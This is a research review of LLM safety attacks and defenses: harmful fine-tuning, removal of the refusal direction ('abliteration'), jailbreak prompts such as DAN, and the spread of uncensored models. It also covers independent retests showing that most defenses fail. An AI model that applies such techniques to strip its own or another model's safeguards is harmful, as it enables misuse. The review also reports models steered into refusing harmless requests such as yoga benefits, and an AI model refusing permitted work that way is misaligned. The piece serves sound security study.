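Qi and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times and got above 60% with all three, close to the original model's score. Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks more reliable. They also found hidden knowledge in the first released version of TAR without further training. Presenting the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full answers raised the score from about 25% to more than 45%.

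A second version of TAR fixed this last problem, which its creators had traced to biology text in the wrong part of their training data. But the new version often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Both versions had also lost other abilities. On a test of school mathematics, the original model scored 74.4% and the two TAR versions scored 1.5% and 4.8%. Both also complied more often than the original model with harmful requests unrelated to weapons.

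Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first training steps produced enormous gradients, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Ordinary adjustments to the training run avoided this problem, which closely resembled the obfuscated gradients in the image defenses of 2018.

Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may make some attacks harder, but they object that researchers had claimed much more than they had tested. They compare a well-stated claim to the rating of a safe, which may mean only that the safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The retest was possible because both teams had published their models and code, so in this case openness about defenses helped as much as openness about attacks.

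### Retests in 2026

Newer defenses have not clearly solved the problem. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defenses on four open-weight models by running the same attack for longer. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start. This counts even small increases, the smallest being 0.022 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, but the average was 0.372. On Llama 3.1, under the strongest of three attack settings, all six defended models ended with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

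One defense, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model. But the defended Zephyr was much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.425 on a set of general tests, compared with 0.664 without the defense. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to search for the best attack on each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. They counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test. The most effective attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model's knowledge score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original.

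Their results against a deliberately weakened attack were more encouraging. After they tuned a defense called Booster for that attack, it cut one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses may be useful against careless or half-hearted fine-tuning, even if a determined attacker can get past them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that models defended against fine-tuning were still vulnerable to attacks that don't require it.

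Publishing the attacks therefore gave defenders a well-defined problem and, later, better ways to test their defenses. There is much less evidence that it led to a durable defense for open-weight models. Dozens of defense papers followed, but the outside tests suggest that most defenses that can be built into a released model delay a determined attacker at best.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A different approach is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If the developer has filtered the data, the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it, which should take more expertise and computation.

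*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach, and Huang and colleagues report that filtering reduced the effect of harmful fine-tuning in its experiments on hazardous biology. It is the only defense in their table applied during pretraining. Other researchers had already selected pretraining data more strictly to make models less abusive when Qi and colleagues suggested it in their 2023 attack paper. Qi and colleagues warned that a model might still work out harmful answers from the remaining data. Filtering is also unlikely to help much with harms such as harassment or simple fraud, which require no rare knowledge. None of the three retests from 2026 included *Deep Ignorance*, so they can't show whether it would hold up better than TAR did.

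Even developers with no defense against fine-tuning attacks can use them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer reported doing this before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of that work, harmful fine-tuning increased the model's biological and cybersecurity risks only slightly. OpenAI had learned of Qi and colleagues' attack privately in 2023 and had plenty of fine-tuning expertise, so it might have run such tests even if nobody had published the attack.

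## The 2024 refusal-direction paper and its follow-up

Fine-tuning attacks showed that a little training can undo a model's safety behavior, but they did not explain how the model produces that behavior. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave a partial answer in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that one direction in the activations governed much of the refusal behavior in all 13 open-weight chat models they studied. The paper presents an attack but is also basic science, so it has influenced both defenses and research on how models work.

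### One direction in 13 models

As a model processes a text, its activations at any point form a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions. If a model has a direction for French, for example, its activations will lie further along that direction when the text is in French. Someone with white-box access can measure how strongly the concept is present, or steer the model by strengthening or weakening it.

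In October 2023 a team led by Andy Zou, who had led the GCG paper three months earlier, introduced representation engineering, a set of methods for reading and controlling concepts inside a model, including harmlessness. The same year, Nina Panickssery and others tried activation steering on Llama 2. According to Arditi and colleagues, the steering changed how often the model refused in multiple-choice questions but not in long answers. Panickssery also proposed looking for a refusal direction, and in 2023 Arditi and Obeso posted early experiments on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The idea was already public when Arditi and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2024.

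Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they suppressed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too. One version of Google's Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The strengthening test matters because suppressing a direction could stop refusals simply by damaging the model. Models with the direction suppressed also kept nearly all their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, although they did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

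The attack's success rate varied with the model and the system prompt. On HarmBench requests, it succeeded 79.2% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, about the same as GCG. Against the similar-sized Llama 2, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with Meta's system prompt and 79.9% without it. The higher figure is more relevant to an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt.

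Arditi and colleagues used the same direction to study GCG. In one small model, a GCG-style suffix suppressed the refusal direction and drew the model's attention away from the harmful request. This was a first account of why a string of gibberish can stop a refusal, though it was based on a single suffix. They named the direction for its effect and acknowledged that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

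### The case for publishing it

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for attackers. It could remove the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, and unlike fine-tuning it needed no examples of harmful answers. But they believed it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models", since people already knew how to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The researchers also released their code.

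This argument is more about what attackers could already do than how easily they could do it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a cheaper and simpler method extends the "Goldilocks zone" to less skilled people, and the later spread of uncensored models is a test of how much that mattered.

Arditi and colleagues hoped to build scientific agreement about the limits of current safety techniques, which they thought would inform policy and research, but they did not promise a fix. The fine-tuning papers had already given policymakers much of the evidence for those limits, so the new contribution was mainly an explanation of how refusal works.

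### Is refusal really one-dimensional?

Other researchers soon disputed the explanation. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of comparing average activations. In every model they tested, they found whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call these regions concept cones and define one as:

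$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_N$ are $N$ orthogonal directions, and the $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of each in the mixture. Any mixture with no negative $\lambda_i$ should also control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions, although in smaller models some mixtures in the larger cones worked poorly.

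Directions at right angles could still be parts of one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one of two such directions, the other weakened in the model's later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if suppressing either one left the other's strength unchanged throughout the model. Several directions passed this stricter test, and suppressing more of them together removed more refusals. But the search may have missed mechanisms that work differently, because the team trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which it had generated using the original refusal direction.

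Neither result strictly contradicts the other. Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't prove it is the only one, just as either of two switches wired in series can turn off a lamp. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. It found that a single direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions work about equally well. Even five dimensions did not reliably capture refusals in other contexts.

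Two other studies compared different reasons for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) measured a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the choice of direction can change whether a model says it doesn't know the answer or cites safety. The original claim is therefore fairly accurate about controlling safety refusals, but it doesn't fully describe how models represent refusal.

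### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal are two different directions in a model's internal representations. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request. A model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and Zhao and colleagues also found cases in which a model refused a request it internally represented as harmless.

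This matters for defense because a jailbreak that stops a model from refusing may leave its recognition of harm intact. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes Zhao and colleagues' results this way. If so, a developer could look inside the model for signs that it recognized harm, even after an attack has suppressed the refusal. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the model starts its answer. It proposes a fine-tuning method that links the two, so that recognizing harm leads to refusal more reliably.

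A count of defense papers would include *HARC* but miss most of the work that led to it. Wollschläger and colleagues built no defense, but their paper tests Arditi and colleagues' central claim, a much closer connection than a passing citation. Some of this research would probably have happened anyway, because the representation-engineering team had already argued in 2023 that harmfulness and refusal are distinct, and another group had done so by early 2024.

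Understanding refusal better can also help attackers, as Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge. They justify publication partly by arguing that their findings require white-box access and so are mainly useful for improving defenses rather than "compromising deployed systems". That is reasonable for closed models, but people also deploy open-weight models, which give attackers white-box access.

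### Three defenses aimed at the refusal direction

Between September 2024 and September 2025, three teams that shared no authors with Arditi and colleagues published defenses against this attack. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) published the first, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, three months after the attack paper. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) followed in May 2025 with *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* ("abliteration" is a common name for permanently removing the refusal direction from a model). Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a third method, DeepRefusal, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*.

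The teams reported these results against attacks on the refusal direction:

| Defense | Measure | Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-feature adversarial training (Yu and colleagues) | Attack success rate | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| | | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| | | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 18.8% |
| Extended refusal (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Harmful requests still refused | Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
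| | | Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| | | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | Attack success rate | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| | | Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 36.9% |
| | | Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 0.0% |

The figures are not comparable between teams. Even for the undefended Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues measured a success rate of 53.3% and Xie and colleagues measured 92.5%. The two teams used different requests and judged the answers differently.

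**Refusal-feature adversarial training.** Yu and colleagues began by asking what ordinary jailbreaks do inside a model. They found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks all moved the activations away from refusal along roughly the same direction. When they restored the direction to its usual strength, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. They concluded that a developer could imitate many attacks at once by suppressing this direction during training. In simplified form, their method looks for weights $\theta$ that solve:

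$$\min_{\theta}\; p\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta;\tilde h)+(1-p)\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta;h)+L_{\text{help}}(\theta;h)$$

- $h$ stands for the model's normal activations, and $\tilde h$ for its activations with the refusal direction suppressed.
- $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests.
- $L_{\text{help}}$ is low when it answers harmless ones well.
- $p$ is the probability of suppressing the direction on a given harmful request.

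The first term trains the model to refuse when its usual signal is missing, so it must learn to use other signals. Every few training steps, the team recalculates the direction, which shifts as the weights change.

Yu and colleagues' method is adversarial training without the compute-heavy search for an attack. It needs 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning, while R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, needs 2,566 times as many. Their method also generalized better, cutting PAIR's success rate on Mistral 7B from 69.7% to 21.8%, while R2D2's training cut it to 39.5%. A white-box finding therefore led to a defense against prompt-based attacks that is also useful to developers of closed models.

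The theoretical support is weaker than these results. To show that suppressing the direction comes close to the worst possible attack, Yu and colleagues compared it with 99 random changes to the activations. Most random changes in such a large space probably have little to do with refusal, so outperforming them is easy. They also found GCG prompts that still worked, often by getting the model to switch to Italian or slang, neither of which was covered by the requests used to measure the direction.

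**Extended refusal.** Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are uniform. If a model almost always refuses with the same short apology, training may concentrate the behavior in one place. They fine-tuned models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a longer answer containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal, and the reason for it. They added 5,711 ordinary examples to keep the models useful.

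The attack then removed few refusals and did more damage to the model. It lowered the defended Llama 2's score on a general knowledge test from 46.4% to 41.8%, and the undefended version's from 47.5% to 46.8%. This fits the idea that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. The defense also makes every refusal longer, which users may find tiresome. Abu Shairah and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had addressed this attack, but Yu and colleagues had done so eight months before, so even specialists can apparently miss a published defense.

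In DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues also suppress the refusal direction during training, but at randomly chosen layers and points in the text. In some training examples, the answer already begins with harmful text, and the model has to break off and refuse. They want the model to recover its ability to refuse even after an attack has suppressed the direction or started a harmful answer.

They summarize the result as a reduction in attack success of about 95%, but the attack on the refusal direction still succeeded against the defended Llama 2 on more than a third of requests. A different attack, which disguises requests as computer code, worked 73.5% of the time on the defended Mistral 7B. The defense also lowered Llama 3's score on a conversation test from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. With the random suppression, the defended model refused 28.5% of harmless requests that looked risky, compared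 with 20.0% without it.

Xie and colleagues calculate the refusal direction once, before training. When they tried recalculating it during training, as Yu and colleagues do, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B. They were testing a variant of DeepRefusal, not properly retesting the earlier method, but the result suggests that the success of such defenses depends on details of the training.

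### An outside retest

In November 2026, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase reported a proper retest in *INSEP*. They retrained six published defenses on eight models and ran five attacks against them. Their score combines resistance to the attacks with the quality of the model's answers and the general knowledge it retains, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or writing nonsense.

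By this score, Yu and colleagues' method was worse than no defense on five of the eight models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered harm under the basic refusal-direction attack only from 0.80 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made the model more vulnerable to an attacker who writes the first words of its answer, raising harm from 0.10 to 0.53. Brugere and colleagues were promoting their own defense, which scored best, and they used each rival's default settings on models that its creators had mostly not tested. Even so, the result is poor enough to cast doubt on how well Yu and colleagues' method works on other models. Brugere and colleagues did not rerun extended refusal or DeepRefusal.

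They also found that the creators of earlier defenses had tested them against at most one attack of this type. Several newer defenses make the direction harder to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) disguises the direction, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a false signal for the attacker to remove, and Brugere and colleagues train the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction. The image defenses that hid their gradients are a reason for caution, because the underlying weakness remained. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who searches again for the best direction on the defended model.

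Fine-tuning gets around all seven defenses. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a small Llama model, the defended versions had harm scores between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended one. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because it did not distinguish between the defenses. For an open-weight developer, the defenses' failure against fine-tuning may be the most important result in the paper, because an attacker can use whichever method works.

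### Published and adopted defenses

Yu, Abu Shairah, Xie and their colleagues all added their defenses to copies of models that were already public, and none of the three teams reports that a developer used its method in a release. Meta is the most obvious candidate to have done so, because the 2024 defense paper's four authors all had Meta affiliations and one of their test models was Meta's Llama 3. But Meta's product teams may never have used the method.

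The defense papers alone do not prove that developers adopted these defenses. The best public evidence would come from model cards and technical reports, in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. A card that named one of these defenses would confirm its use in that model, though a company could use a similar method without naming it.

Tests of released models are only indirect evidence, since a model can resist an attack for unrelated reasons. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were not always harder to strip of refusal.

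A developer might decline these defenses for practical reasons. *Decoy Direction Optimization* argues that retraining every release is hard to sustain when new models appear so quickly. Computing time can't be the whole explanation for small models, because Xie and colleagues needed only about 45 minutes on one processor. The developer would also have to check that the model had not become less capable or more prone to refuse harmless requests. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can still avoid the protection by fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model would adopt such a defense mainly for its effect on ordinary jailbreaks.

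Arditi and colleagues' paper clearly contributed to published defenses, since all three teams built their methods around its finding, but the teams' papers contain no comparable evidence that a released model adopted those defenses.

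## Misuse after publication

Arditi and colleagues did not expect their refusal-direction paper to add much risk, because people could already remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The spread of uncensored models, which are open-weight models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, partly tests that judgment. The security company 10a Labs published the most detailed count of these models, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026.

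### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese or Japanese. It also collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. This produced 17,727 repositories (a repository is a page that holds a model's files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30.3% as false matches. Users had posted the remaining 12,360 between January 2024 and early March 2026:

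| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies, which are easier to run on a home computer | 8,164 |
| Mixtures of uncensored models with other models | 547 |
| Datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious | 178 |

10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgments, so its error rate is unknown. The study also leaves out the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories, and files shared directly between people. These omissions make the totals too low, while sorting errors could make them too high or too low.

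On average, each original has 2.4 compressed copies, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. 10a Labs argues that the copies make uncensored models hard to remove, because deleting an original leaves them on other accounts and websites. But the concentration also gives Hugging Face a few obvious accounts to act against. One of the three, which had posted 936 copies, disappeared from the site after the study's data collection. 10a Labs writes that the account's models survive elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

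### The paper, the tool and easier distribution

Three developments could have increased the supply or use of these models. The refusal-direction paper appeared in June 2024. In late 2025 a developer released a tool that automates the method, and models made with it first appeared on Hugging Face that November. A separate registry that lets users download and start a compressed model with one command gradually became well established around the middle of 2025.

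| Development | Date | New original models | New applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction paper | June 2024 | No separate figure | About 30 a month around this time |
| Easier distribution | Mid-2025 | No separate figure | Growth accelerated, reaching 140–188 a month by late 2025 |
| Automated tool | November 2025 | About 89 a month in the 22 months before, about 338 a month in the 4.5 months after | Already growing quickly |

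The tool clearly contributed to the jump in original models. People used it to make 132 of them in its first month, or 55.5% of that month's total, and 54% of those made in the first quarter of 2026. Before it appeared, a user needed to understand a model's internals. The number of accounts making uncensored models has since grown from about 640 to at least 1,055. Of the people who used the tool, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. These figures fit Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that an easy-to-use tool helps people who could not have applied the underlying research themselves.

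But if the tool made about 54% of the 338 models a month, it can't account for the whole increase, because other methods made about 155, still well above the earlier average of 89. Output may also have been growing before the tool arrived. If it had climbed from 30 models a month to almost 150, the average could still have been 89, but output would have slightly more than doubled when the tool arrived instead of nearly quadrupling. Some of the tool's users would presumably have made models with older methods anyway. On the other hand, 21% of the originals carry no sign of how they were made, so the tool's share may be higher than 54%.

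The growth in applications, by contrast, accelerated several months before the tool existed, so the tool can't have started the acceleration. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. It attributes the acceleration to the registry, which 43% of the projects mention in their documentation, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use a single family of uncensored models, mainly because the registry offers it by default. The creator of that family was already removing refusals through fine-tuning in 2023, so the most widely used models owe little to the refusal-direction paper, although at least one recent version seems to combine fine-tuning with the paper's method.

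The case for distribution is plausible, but it rests on timing and on what the projects mention. 10a Labs gives no comparison with GitHub projects that use ordinary open models. If those also grew about fivefold, the growth in uncensored applications would need no special explanation. The supply of models to modify was also changing. Chinese models rose from 1% of the base models behind new uncensored releases in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family.

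The series is least useful for measuring the paper's effect, because it begins only five months before the paper appeared. 10a Labs also reports a single average for the whole period up to the tool's release, combining the months before and after publication. Measuring the effect would require counts that start earlier.

### Counts that begin before the paper

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face as of July 2025 by tracing which models and datasets each one came from. They tested 84 of these and judged all of them uncensored, although the models answered only 69% of harmful requests on average.

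Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. This growth began more than a year before the refusal-direction paper and six months before the first of the academic papers on fine-tuning attacks, so hobbyists had apparently worked out how to remove refusals without them. The monthly figures are not comparable with those from 10a Labs, because about three-quarters of the models Lin and colleagues counted are compressed copies. Their count also includes models such as the original Mistral 7B, which had no safety training to remove.

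Their breakdown by method is more useful for judging the paper's effect. They found 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning, the older approach, and 548 made by removing the refusal direction. A year after the paper, models made the older way still outnumbered the others by about three to one, partly because the count includes models that predate the paper.

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska, which found that by May 2026 models with the refusal direction removed had come to outnumber those altered in other ways. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them, compared with about 600 in 2024. The higher figure probably includes many compressed copies, so it does not mean that people had altered 6,000 different models.

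Arditi and colleagues released their code, someone published a tutorial for hobbyists the same month, and Lin and colleagues found six different public scripts for the method, so a lack of code does not explain the delay. The main thing missing until late 2025 was a packaged tool. Packaging the method therefore seems to have done more to spread it than publishing the paper and code did. The tool still depended on the published method, so the paper may have had a delayed effect. The size of that effect depends on whether someone else would have developed the method from the experiments already posted online in 2023.

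A third count provides the best evidence of a quicker effect. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face by September 2025, with the fastest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the jailbreak paper came out. But it also found that jumps in the count tended to follow the release of new base models, starting with Llama 2 in July 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the timing fits either explanation equally well.

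Sokhansanj also saw growth slowing by the summer of 2025, which makes it less likely that the surge after the tool's release merely continued an earlier trend. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably contains some models that nobody altered to remove refusals. But the labels do seem to identify models that refuse less often. On 50 unsafe prompts, 20 of the modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones.

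The most recent figure is from July 2026, when Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. This is about half of what 10a Labs had found by March, but the count includes only models with certain tags, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

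### From available models to harm

None of these counts measures harm. People download uncensored models for fiction, for security research, or because they dislike being refused. Downloads indicate use slightly better. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million across the whole collection, but a single ordinary version of Qwen had 38.4 million, and one person may download the same model many times.

The share of applications classed as malicious depends heavily on who classifies them. 10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 projects, or 25%, as explicitly designed for hacking, fraud, malware or other content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called all the others ambiguous, although 16% of the projects just process documents. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models, and the reviewers considered most benign and only 14, or 6%, malicious.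 All 14 offer role-play or storytelling that Lin and colleagues label "not safe for work", and one imitates Hitler and produces hate speech. 10a Labs' data run later, but the two studies used different searches and definitions, so the difference doesn't show that malicious projects have become more common. Neither study measured how many people used the projects or whether anyone was hurt.

Lin and colleagues found clearer signs of misuse among commercial services. One sexual role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues found that two of its models belonged to the fine-tuned family that also dominates the GitHub projects, so the refusal-direction paper probably had little to do with this case.

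They also searched three underground forums and narrowed 16,106 listings to 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised services for purposes such as writing malicious code, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build a cheaper substitute. The operators of at least two of the advertised services claimed to use GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that never had safety training. If the claims were true, these operators didn't need a white-box jailbreak or any other attack.

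A user on one cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated tool, according to research that WYSU cites. In a chat room for Islamic State supporters, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Neither anecdote shows that a crime followed, and the second doesn't identify the model or how it had been altered. But the first connects a would-be criminal to a tool based on published white-box research.

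The potential for harm also depends on what the underlying model can do. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in September 2026 and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request. A refusal-free copy of such a model is far more useful to a criminal than a refusal-free copy of a 2024 model, so a lack of serious incidents in the early years is only limited reassurance.

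Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but they may not cover a model that simply never refuses. In October 2026 the site removed one model advertised for offensive hacking, while others with similar descriptions stayed up. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models. The tool's developer was less troubled, and told NPR that criminal use follows from AI models being tools.

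### Handwritten jailbreaks in circulation

Someone who wants to misuse a closed model usually has to get past its safeguards with a prompt. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest early collection of prompts that people were sharing. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

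Most people who shared these prompts seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts and examined the 11 largest groups. All 11 relied on ordinary language, for example by asking the model to play a character with no rules or by presenting the request as fiction. The best prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an attacker could usually succeed by copying text from a website.

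These findings leave open whether anyone was sharing suffixes found with gradients. Shen and colleagues treated GCG and similar methods as a separate subject and didn't search their collection for the output of these methods. They described the smaller groups' strategies in less detail, and their data end only five months after the GCG paper. A few suffixes could have circulated without appearing in the results.

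The collection does show a company responding to public jailbreaks. Prompts from the main groups worked 68.5% of the time on average against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The June version was almost as vulnerable, but the rate fell to 10.3% on the November version. When Shen and colleagues combined some of the failed prompts with a harmless arithmetic question, the model still refused, which suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognize the jailbreaks themselves. Small changes in wording weakened this protection, raising the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Companies appear to have handled the published GCG suffixes in much the same way.

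Later community jailbreaks seem less effective. In *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracks jailbreaks as they appear online, prompts from Discord succeeded 3.9% of the time against Claude models and 1.6% against OpenAI's. *PrompTrend* and the earlier study selected and scored their prompts differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Discord was the first known source of 42.9% of the jailbreaks, which suggests amateurs on chat servers were still supplying many of them two years after GCG.

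### Looking for gradient-based attacks in crime

None of the studies discussed here documents a criminal using a suffix found with GCG or a similar method. In their review of earlier research on malicious AI services, Lin and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts and uncensored models as the two main ways to build such services. Their own search of underground forums covered only uncensored models, so it could not have found a trade in suffixes.

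Evidence from older kinds of AI supports the same conclusion. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) reports "a striking absence of documented cases" in which attackers caused harm with gradient-based adversarial examples, after more than a decade of research. By then, the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples had over 18,000 citations. But the discussion mainly concerns image classifiers and malware detectors, and an attacker has more to gain directly from a jailbroken chat model.

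Microsoft's testers reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes their attempts to break the company's own systems. They repeat a saying from an earlier study that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". In that study, researchers examined 100 suspected attacks on a detection system and found simple tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Microsoft advises testers to try simple methods first. This advice is based on the testers' relevant experience rather than a survey of criminals who use language models.

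AI companies can notice GCG more easily than outsiders can, because they see the text users send, where its gibberish suffixes would stand out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda summarize reports from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, up to January 2025. In these reports, attackers mostly asked chatbots for ordinary help, such as debugging malicious code or explaining a vulnerability. These requests may not need a jailbreak, since a programmer with honest intentions might ask the same thing.

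Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic calls them its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Such a report can establish that someone used a method, but not how common the method is. It also can't cover misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

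The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals never use gradient-based suffixes, but there is good reason to think that few do. GCG is slow, and its suffixes may not work on the closed model the attacker is targeting. It is easier to copy a handwritten prompt or use an uncensored model, which needs no jailbreak. For the same reason, publishing GCG has probably done little harm so far. The refusal-direction paper carries a greater risk of misuse because its method is now available as a packaged tool.

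## How much defense research there is, and whether it works

The possible harms of publishing attacks include uncensored models and copied prompts. The benefit is supposed to be better defenses, which depends on researchers choosing to build them and on the defenses holding up. Counts of papers across AI security give some evidence of whether researchers are building defenses, and independent tests give better evidence of whether those defenses hold up.

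### Attack papers and defense papers

In May 2026 Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University published *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, which counts 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. Zhang collected the works cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which review an established area of research, and removed duplicates. A work counted as an attack if it mainly demonstrated or improved a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defense if it mainly prevented, detected or limited attacks. Benchmarks, datasets and surveys counted as neither.

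Attack papers outnumber defense papers in 12 of the 16 reviews, but two reviews strongly affect the overall ratio. One, about black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. The other, about mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attack papers per defense paper. The ratio would fall to 1.10 without the black-box review and rise to 1.92 without the review of robustness guarantees.

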